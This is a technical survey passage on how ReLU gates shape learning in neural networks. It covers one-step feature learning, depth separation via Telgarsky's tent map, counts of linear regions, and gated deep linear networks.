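Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculated how a single training step changes random features. They considered a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, Gaussian inputs and output weights $a_j$ of size about $1/\sqrt N$. They took one gradient step on the first layer, then fitted the output layer by ridge regression on new examples. Using new examples avoids the dependence on labels described at the start of this section, which would have made the calculation much harder.

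For a ReLU, shifted to have mean zero, the gradient step changes the weights of unit $j$ by $\frac{\eta a_j}{n}\sum_i y_i g_{ij}x_i$, as before. If we split each gate into its mean and the rest, this becomes

$$\eta a_j\left[\frac12\,\hat\beta + \frac1n\sum_i y_i\big(g_{ij}-\tfrac12\big)x_i\right], \qquad \hat\beta = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

The first term has the same direction for every unit, so it forms a matrix of rank one. The second term is not small for any single unit, and with a linear target and as many examples as inputs, its squared length is half that of the first. But its direction differs from unit to unit, so the largest singular value of its matrix is smaller than that of the first by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Gate averaging therefore gives the wrong update for each unit but still finds the direction common to all the updates.

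This direction, $\hat\beta$, is an estimate of the linear part of the target. If the target depends on the input only through $\beta_\star\cdot x$, where $\beta_\star$ has length 1, the squared cosine between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta_\star$ tends to

$$\frac{c_1^2}{c_1^2 + \frac dn\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]} ,$$

where $c_1$ is the target's linear coefficient and the labels have mean zero. For a noiseless linear target and $n = d$, the angle is 45 degrees. If the target has no linear part, $\hat\beta$ is unrelated to $\beta_\star$.

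After the step, the pre-activation of unit $j$ is approximately

$$w_j\cdot x + \kappa_j\,(\hat\beta\cdot x), \qquad \kappa_j = \tfrac12\eta a_j .$$

If $\eta$ stays constant as the network grows, every $\kappa_j$ tends to zero. The units still move in a common direction, which can create an outlying singular value in the weight matrix. With two units and four examples per input dimension and a linear target of variance 1, the outlier appears if $\eta$ exceeds about 2.1.

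Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activation functions, Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of these small steps if the Gaussian model uses the updated weights. A step lowers the test error, but not below the variance of the target's non-linear part, which is the lowest error a linear predictor can reach. The theorem does not cover the ReLU. In a simulation with ReLU units and $\eta = 0.2$, the Gaussian predictions were accurate early in a run of 50 steps, but other experiments showed that equivalence may fail if the first layer trains for longer.

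If $\eta$ grows like $\sqrt N$, the $\kappa_j$ no longer tend to zero, and many units respond to the same variable $u = \hat\beta\cdot x$. Averaging over ReLU units with similar $\kappa_j$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\max(0,\,t+\kappa u)] = \kappa u\,\Phi(\kappa u) + \varphi(\kappa u),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of a standard normal variable. For $\kappa = 1$, this average is 0.01 at $u=-2$, 0.40 at $u=0$ and 2.01 at $u=2$. It is a smoothed ReLU of the learned direction, and adding more units does not turn it into a linear function plus independent noise.

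The output layer can use such averages to fit a non-linear target. If both the activation function and the target are erf, no linear predictor can have an error below 0.040, or 9% of the target's variance. After one large step, the network's error is at most proportional to $d/n$, so it beats every linear predictor once there are enough examples per input dimension. Ba and colleagues proved a similar advantage for tanh. But their bound doesn't cover the ReLU, because it requires a bounded activation function, and it is useful only if the activation function suits the target. They expect most targets to need more than one step.

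### Larger steps and a second step

Between these two step sizes, the network picks up non-linear features one degree at a time. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, let the step size grow like $n^\alpha$. They expanded the new features in powers of $u$. The term of degree $k$ has a singular value of order

$$n^{k\alpha}\cdot\sqrt n\cdot n^{-(k-1)/2} ,$$

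while the largest singular values of the random features are of order $\sqrt n$. The term stands out if $\alpha > (k-1)/(2k)$, which gives these thresholds:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Corresponding step sizes for $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants | Powers of $u$ that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13.3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 13.3 to 15.8 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

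A ReLU has no cubic term because its non-linear part, $|t|/2$, is even. It does have a quadratic term, so a ReLU network starts to learn the quadratic part of the target when $\alpha$ exceeds ¼.

Moniri and colleagues proved that the training and test errors stay the same in the limit if we keep these powers exact and use the Gaussian replacement only for the untrained part of the features. Wen and colleagues' conditional Gaussian model corrects the prediction for random features in a similar way. In simulations with a shifted ReLU, 1,000 examples, 500 units and 300 inputs, a step of $n^{0.29}\approx 7.4$ produced two outlying singular values, as the theory predicts. But at this size the quadratic range of step sizes spans less than a factor of two, so the experiment cannot locate the thresholds precisely.

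According to Moniri and colleagues, Dandi and colleagues showed that when the number of examples $n$ is proportional to the input dimension $d$, one gradient step can learn only one direction of a target that depends on several. If the target depends on a single direction, one step needs about $d^k$ examples to learn it, where $k$ is the degree of the target's lowest-degree Hermite term.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, asked whether a second step removes these limits. With step sizes that grow like $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, both exponents below ½, the second step can add up to

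$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor$$

new directions. If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 < \tfrac12$, it adds none, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one step of size $\eta_1+\eta_2$. For the boundary case of a step proportional to $\sqrt N$, they cite Cui and colleagues (2024), whose analysis shows that the part of the first update outside the shared direction acts like extra random noise in the initial weights.

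What the new directions contain depends on whether the second step reuses the training examples. In the second gradient, the term for the $k$-th new direction weights example $i$ by $y_i(\hat\beta\cdot x_i)^k$. On a reused example, $\hat\beta\cdot x_i$ includes $\frac dn y_i$ from the example's own label. For the noiseless target $y = z^3-3z$ with $z=\beta_\star\cdot x$, which has no linear part, the second new direction then has an inner product with $\beta_\star$ of

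$$\Big(\frac dn\Big)^2\,\mathbb{E}[z\,y^3] = 324\Big(\frac dn\Big)^2 .$$

With fresh examples, the inner product is zero. Moniri and Hassani confirmed the difference in a tanh network with 14,000 inputs, 20,000 units and 40,000 examples. The network can find the direction here because its weights depend on the training data, a dependence that the one-step theory avoids by using fresh examples. This target is an odd cubic, so a ReLU network without biases still could not learn it.

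### A linear target does not make a ReLU network linear

All these departures from linearity involve non-linear targets or non-Gaussian data. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) removed both by training a ReLU network on Gaussian inputs with the linear target $y = \beta\,\theta_\star\cdot x$, where $\theta_\star$ has length 1. The network had one hidden layer and no biases. They trained both layers together, one example at a time, starting from very small weights.

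At first, gate averaging gives the exact mean update. The network's output is negligible, so the target alone drives each unit, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_\star\cdot x)\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0\}\,x\big] = \tfrac12\theta_\star$$

for every non-zero $w$. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ give the same value of $(\theta_\star\cdot x)\,x$, and the unit is on for exactly one of them, so the gate halves the mean whatever the direction of $w$. Each unit's output weight and its component along $\theta_\star$ or $-\theta_\star$ then reinforce each other, as in a deep linear network. The other components hardly change, so every unit turns towards one of these two directions, depending on the sign of its output weight.

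Once the output is no longer negligible, the ReLU network and its gate-averaged version differ. For example, gate averaging turns a network that outputs $2\beta\max(0,\theta_\star\cdot x)$ into $\beta\,\theta_\star\cdot x$, which fits the target exactly. But the real network is wrong by $\beta\,|\theta_\star\cdot x|$ on every input, so its squared error equals that of a network that always outputs zero.

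A ReLU network needs units in both directions, because each group is on for only half of the inputs. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the combined strengths of the two groups. The averaged network fits the target whenever $P_++P_-=2\beta$, whereas the ReLU network needs $P_+=P_-=\beta$. Tsikouras and colleagues show that each strength approximately follows its own logistic curve,

$$P \;\longrightarrow\; P + \frac{\tau}{\beta}\,P\,(\beta-P),$$

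where $\tau$ is the rescaled learning rate. This is the same kind of curve as for a single mode in Saxe and colleagues' solution, but the ReLU network has two of them for a target with only one mode. After alignment, it behaves much like two linear networks that each handle half of the inputs, similar to a gated linear network, in which the gates depend on the input but not on the trained weights.

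The alignment results from training, since the loss does not require it. With four or more units, infinitely many other arrangements fit the target exactly. For example, a pair of units with opposite weights can produce $w\cdot x$ for any direction $w$, and two such pairs can add up to the target. If training started at one of these arrangements, it would stay there.

Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, for a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$, with high probability every unit ends within an angle of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of $\theta_\star$ or $-\theta_\star$, and the root-mean-square error is at most of order $\beta\varepsilon$. The guarantee requires initial strengths of order $\varepsilon^4$ and a learning rate of order $\varepsilon^3$, both much smaller than usual. Within each group, a unit's final share is nearly proportional to the square of the sum of its initial output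 weight's magnitude and its initial component along the group's direction. The trained weights therefore still depend on the random initial weights, although the learned function does not.

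## What depth computes, and what input-dependent gates preserve

A network with averaged gates computes a linear function, however many layers it has. If the gates depend on the input, two hidden units per layer are enough for each layer to double the number of linear pieces.

### Folding an interval

The example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It uses the tent map

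$$T(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma\big(x-\tfrac12\big), \qquad 0 \leq x \leq 1 .$$

The first unit is on for every positive input. The second switches on at ½, so $T$ rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls back to 0 with slope −2. (Telgarsky wraps another ReLU around the formula, which only matters outside the interval.)

Applying $T$ twice gives four pieces. As $x$ moves from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ covers the whole interval, so $T(T(x))$ goes up and down once. As $x$ moves from ½ to 1, $T(x)$ covers the interval in reverse, and $T(T(x))$ goes up and down again. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces in the same way, so $k$ layers of two units each give $2^k$ pieces. Twenty layers, with 40 hidden units in total, give 1,048,576 pieces.

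If $g_j(x)$ is the gate of the second unit in layer $j$, that layer multiplies the slope by $2 - 4g_j(x)$, which is either 2 or −2. The slope of the whole network is

$$\prod_{j=1}^k \big(2 - 4\,g_j(x)\big) = \pm 2^k .$$

For example, three layers map the input 0.3 to 0.6, then to 0.8, then to 0.4. The second unit is off in the first layer and on in the other two, so the slope at 0.3 is 2·(−2)·(−2) = 8.

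If we replace every gate by ½, each layer computes $x - 2(x-\tfrac12) = 1 - x$, so the network computes $1-x$ at odd depths and $x$ at even depths. If we instead replace each gate by its true frequency for inputs spread evenly over the interval, which is 1 for the first unit and ½ for the second, every layer outputs the constant 1, although the average of $T$ is ½. Either way, the averaged network has one linear piece at any depth.

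This failure occurs because averaging discards the information the gates contain about the input. Each of the $2^k$ patterns of $g_1, \dots, g_k$ occurs on an interval of length $2^{-k}$, so together these gates determine the input to within $2^{-k}$. Because the intervals have equal length, the gates are also exactly independent for evenly spread inputs, and each is equally likely to be on or off, so dependence between layers does not cause the failure.

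### What shallow networks cannot match

Adding two piecewise linear functions with $a$ and $b$ pieces gives at most $a+b$ pieces, whereas composing them can give $ab$. Telgarsky uses this to show that a network with one input and $l$ layers of $m$ ReLU units has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one kink, so reproducing the 20-layer tent network exactly takes at least 1,048,575 units.

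A shallow network might still come close without matching every piece. To rule this out, Telgarsky takes the $n = 2^k$ points $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots$ and labels them alternately 0 and 1. The $k$-layer tent network outputs exactly these labels. A function with $t$ pieces crosses ½ at most $2t-1$ times, so as a classifier it is constant on at most $2t$ intervals. At most $4t$ points can lie in intervals that contain one or two points. In every longer interval the labels alternate, so at least a third of them are wrong. The error is therefore at least

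$$\frac{n - 4t}{3n} .$$

With $k = 23$ there are 8.4 million points. A network with two layers of 512 units has at most $1024^2 = n/8$ pieces, so it misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended this to approximation on a cube of any dimension. For every $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the cube, from every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units. The deep network has fewer units than the shallow networks are allowed only when $k \geq 13$. At $k = 13$, it has 4,402 layers and 6,603 units, while the shallow networks can have up to 13 layers and 8,192 units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sharper version, in which the target is the tent map composed $L^2+2$ times and networks with $L$ layers and $2^L$ units are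 off by at least 1/32.

The lower bound also covers some convolutional networks and boosted decision trees. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the advantage to composition rather than high-dimensional geometry, since one input coordinate is enough. Eldan and Shamir showed that three layers can beat two, but their separation needs many input dimensions.

### Typical networks have far fewer pieces

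Telgarsky's theorems concern the best possible weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, asked how many pieces a network has with ordinary weights. They proved that at initialisation the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the total number of hidden units, regardless of depth.

A hidden unit creates a kink only where its pre-activation crosses zero. If its bias is random and not too concentrated, the average number of crossings is limited by the total distance the rest of the pre-activation moves up and down as the input moves along the segment. The usual initialisation keeps the typical slope about the same in every layer, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of kinks. In the tent network, however, the slope doubles with every layer. The pre-activation in layer $k$ crosses the range from 0 to 1 a total of $2^{k-1}$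 times, passing the second unit's threshold each time.

Hanin and Rolnick also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of the tent construction, which removed most of its pieces. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to 95–98% test accuracy and counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The networks started with about one piece per hidden unit. The count fell slightly early in training, rose again and stayed within a small factor of its initial value.

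In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they bound the average number of regions per unit of volume for inputs of dimension $d$ by

$$\frac{(cN)^d}{d!},$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units and $c$ depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases, but not directly on the depth. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, the formula with $c = 1$ predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions over the whole plane. Networks of this size started out with about that many. Hanin and Rolnick trained them to memorise random labels on random points in the plane, a task that should reward extra regions. The number of regions rose, but only by a small factor. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of the experiments even suggest slightly more regions in shallow networks than in deep ones.

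The bound is much weaker for images. When a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, the bound becomes $2^N$, which is no restriction. For 96 units and 784 pixels, the evidence therefore consists of counts along lines and planes. During training, the gradients and biases could also leave the range the theorem assumes, although there was no sign of this in the experiments.

Hanin and Rolnick conclude that depth may help more with optimisation than with expressing complicated functions. That fits the tasks they tested, but random labels are a poor test of what composition can do. Telgarsky (2016) also proved that any network with few parameters gets at least a quarter of random labels wrong once there are enough points. The number of points required depends mainly on the numbers of parameters and layers, not on the number of pieces. The 20-layer tent network has a million pieces but only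 40 hidden units, so we cannot adjust its pieces one by one. Folding helps when the target repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and random labels have no such pattern.

An average over random weights therefore reveals little about what depth can do, because weights that fold the input are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Random deep networks also make their inputs more and more alike rather than separating nearby points. Telgarsky's theorems do not show that training finds weights that fold the input. But even a typical random network is far from linear. With 96 hidden units, it has about 96 linear pieces along a line, compared with one after gate averaging.

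### Separating the gates from the weights

A theory can keep the gates' dependence on the input and give up only their dependence on the trained weights. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz do this in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* by giving each hidden unit two vectors. One vector, $u$, sets the gate and the other, $w$, sets the output:

$$\mathbf 1\{u\cdot x > 0\}\,(w\cdot x) .$$

With $u = w$ this is a ReLU. With separate vectors, the gradient with respect to $u$ is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent leaves the gates as they were at initialisation.

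If the network has one hidden layer and we absorb the output weights into the $w$'s, the output is linear in the trained weights but still non-linear in the input, and squared error has no spurious local minima. A network with $n$ units and $d$ inputs has $nd$ weights, so roughly $N/d$ units can be enough to fit $N$ examples.

The frozen gates determine how good the best fit can be. In the earlier example with training points at −1, 0 and 1, three different gate patterns had lowest losses of 1/3, 1/4 and 0. Freezing the gates turns one difficult problem into many easy ones, one for each gate pattern, but the pattern still has to be chosen some other way.

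Lakshminarayanan and Singh, whose path formula keeps the gates and the weights in separate vectors, also trained them in separate networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the gates of ordinary ReLU networks change during training and that this change matters for test accuracy. Gates learned in a separate network also generalised well. So freezing random gates at initialisation loses some test accuracy, but the gates and the weights do not have to share parameters.

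### Gated deep linear networks

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen introduced gated deep linear networks in *The neural race reduction* (2022). *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses them to analyse the training of ReLU networks. A gated deep linear network is a graph whose nodes are layers and whose edges are weight matrices, with a gate on each node and edge. The gates are part of the dataset, so each training example includes an input, a target and a list of which parts of the network are on.

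With one hidden layer split into several pathways, the output is

$$f(x_i) = \sum_p g_p^i\, W_2^{(p)}W_1^{(p)}x_i ,$$

where $g_p^i$ is 1 if pathway $p$ is on for example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Under gradient flow, the first matrix of pathway $p$ follows

$$\tau\frac{dW_1^{(p)}}{dt} = \big(W_2^{(p)}\big)^{\!\top}\Big[C_p - \sum_q W_2^{(q)}W_1^{(q)}C_{qp}\Big],$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and

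$$C_p = \frac1N\sum_i g_p^i\,y_i x_i^\top, \qquad C_{qp} = \frac1N\sum_i g_q^i\,g_p^i\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

In a ReLU network, the gates inside these sums can change at every training step, so the solution for deep linear networks does not apply. Here the gates are set in advance, so $C_p$ and $C_{qp}$ are constant. Each pathway behaves like a deep linear network trained on its own part of the data, except that pathways sharing examples also share the errors on those examples.

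The matrices reduce to single numbers if we also assume that the correlation matrices have compatible singular vectors and that the weights align with those vectors, as they tend to do when training starts from small weights. If a pathway shares no examples with the others, each of its modes then follows the same S-shaped learning curve as in a deep linear network. Each mode learns at a speed proportional to its singular value in $C_p$, so pathways with stronger correlations learn first.

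### A race between gating patterns

Jarvis and colleagues look for a gated linear network that produces the same output as a given ReLU network on every training example throughout training. One always exists, because we can copy every gate of the ReLU network at every moment. But that copy is as complicated as the original, so the approach is useful only if a few pathways with fixed gates can produce the same outputs.

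Their first task has four examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| $(-1, -1, -\Delta)$ | −1 |
| $(1, -1, \Delta)$ | 1 |
| $(-1, 1, \Delta)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 1, -\Delta)$ | −1 |

The first two coordinates form the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. The third coordinate separates the classes linearly if $\Delta > 0$. One candidate network has two pathways, one for each class, and learns from the third coordinate at a speed set by the singular value $\Delta/2$. The other has four pathways, one for each example, and learns at a speed set by the singular value $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$.

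| $\Delta$ | Two pathways | Four pathways | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | Four |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 | Four |
| $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.816$ | 0.408 | 0.408 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | Two |

ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and very small initial weights followed the loss curve of whichever gated network learned faster. At $\Delta = 0.5$ a linear boundary would separate the classes, but the ReLU network learns a non-linear one because it learns that one faster. A gate-averaged network could use only the third coordinate, so at $\Delta = 0$ it would learn nothing.

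A ReLU unit can keep these gates fixed. If its weights point at $(1, -1, \Delta)$, its pre-activation is $-\Delta^2$ on both examples of the other class and $\Delta^2 - 2$ on the other example of its own class. For $\Delta$ between 0 and $\sqrt2$, it is therefore on only for the example at $(1, -1, \Delta)$. Training then moves its weights further towards that example, which leaves the gates unchanged. While the weights are small, such a unit grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the singular value in the table, so small differences in this rate lead to large differences in size.

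The second task is closer to multi-task learning. Each input specifies one of eight objects and one of three contexts, and the network must output the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and some in only one. Jarvis and colleagues matched the ReLU network using four pathways. One is always on, and each of the others is on in two of the three contexts. A more obvious design, with one pathway for each context, learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. With four and five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was on in all contexts but one.

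They also argue that the matching network is unique, apart from symmetries such as reordering the units. As part of this argument, they prove that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway cannot raise its largest singular value and therefore cannot speed up learning. They rule out most gating patterns, then compare the last two by simulation.

The match was looser with a second hidden layer. Across 100 runs, the weights aligned with the data at different times, which violates one of the assumptions, and the loss curves varied. The typical loss curves of the ReLU and gated networks still agreed closely, as did their outputs on the plateaus.

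For the main results, Jarvis and colleagues worked out the gates from the structure of each task. They also tested a simple automatic method that records which examples switch on each hidden unit of a ReLU network, every 100 passes through the data and over several training runs, then groups the records by *k*-means clustering. On the three-context task, four clusters recovered the right gates. With fewer clusters, some cluster centres averaged different patterns, which produced gates with values between 0 and 1. The method requires training the ReLU network first, so it cannot predict the gates in advance.

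### Keeping the gates and averaging the rest

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the reverse of gate averaging in trained image classifiers. They split each hidden output into a sign and a magnitude, then ask how much of the network's behaviour the signs carry. For a ReLU, the sign is the gate, with −1 meaning off.

In one test, they replaced each magnitude in the last hidden layer with its average for the given sign and kept the signs. A ReLU unit would then output a fixed number when on and zero when off. They ran this test on feedforward networks with SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With one hidden layer, the simplified network agreed with the original on fewer than 35% of test images. At width 128, agreement rose to about 50% with two hidden layers and 85% with four. With six layers of at least 64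 units each, it exceeded 90%.

Another test used only the signs of the last hidden layer and gave each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar signs. In 540 large models, including ReLU networks, residual networks and vision transformers, this came close to the full model's accuracy.

They also intervened on the hidden layers, using feedforward networks on SVHN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with four activation functions:

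| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Flip 20% of the signs in every hidden layer | Accuracy near chance (about 10%) in all eight cases |
| Make every magnitude random, keep the original signs: ResNet-18 | 93–95% accuracy with all four activation functions |
| The same, feedforward ReLU network | Accuracy falls by about 36 percentage points |
| The same, feedforward tanh network | Accuracy falls by about 2 percentage points |

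Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the two interventions are not equally severe. Errors from the sign flips spread freely through the later layers, but when the researchers randomised the magnitudes, they fixed the signs in every layer to those stored from an undisturbed run. If all the magnitudes in a feedforward network are random, its output depends only on noise and the stored signs of the last hidden layer. But the intact network needed the true magnitudes of the earlier layers to compute those signs. The experiment therefore shows that the final gates carry most of the class information in some networks, but not that a network could compute those gates without magnitudes.

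The sign flips are also an odd test for a ReLU. Flipping a positive output makes it negative, which a ReLU never produces, and flipping a zero does nothing, so the flips don't switch any gate on or off. Flipping a fifth of the signs lowers the cosine between a hidden vector and its original to about 0.6 in a single layer, so a collapse after several layers is not surprising. The plain feedforward ReLU network, the kind that gate averaging is about, lost much more from random magnitudes than the residual networks did.

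In another experiment, Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed apart the gate patterns of images in the same class. A SiLU network still reached 97% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. This suggests that a classifier needs similar gates for images of the same class, though the penalty may have changed other properties too. We cannot express this requirement if the gates are independent of the input. All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, so it may not extend to language models or to regression, where the exact size of the output matters.

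### Where the gates come from

A theory that takes the gates as given may assume most of what it should explain. In the tent network, the second unit in layer $k+1$ is on exactly when $T^k(x) > \tfrac12$. On Telgarsky's alternating points, that gate's state is the correct label. The given gates therefore already encode the result of the folding, and the remaining linear problem is trivial.

The same is true of Jarvis and colleagues' two-pathway network, where one pathway is on for the positive examples and the other for the negative ones. To set the gates for a new input, we would need to know its class. The equivalence with the ReLU network covers only the training examples, so it explains how the training loss falls but not how the network generalises. Jarvis and colleagues follow Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen in treating the gates as data, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of finding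 the gates is a limitation.

The race partly answers this. It suggests that, among the gating patterns a ReLU network can implement, small initial weights select the one that learns fastest. On the XOR task, this correctly predicts from the data alone when the network switches from one pattern to the other. But someone still has to list the candidate patterns, which is easy with four examples and was possible for the contextual tasks, where a single hidden layer allows few useful patterns. With $N$ examples, there are up to $2^N$ ways to switch a single unit on and off across the dataset, and the patterns can change during training. Tsikouras and colleagues derived the final gates from the training dynamics without listing candidates, but only for Gaussian inputs and a linear target, where every unit ends up pointing in one of two directions.
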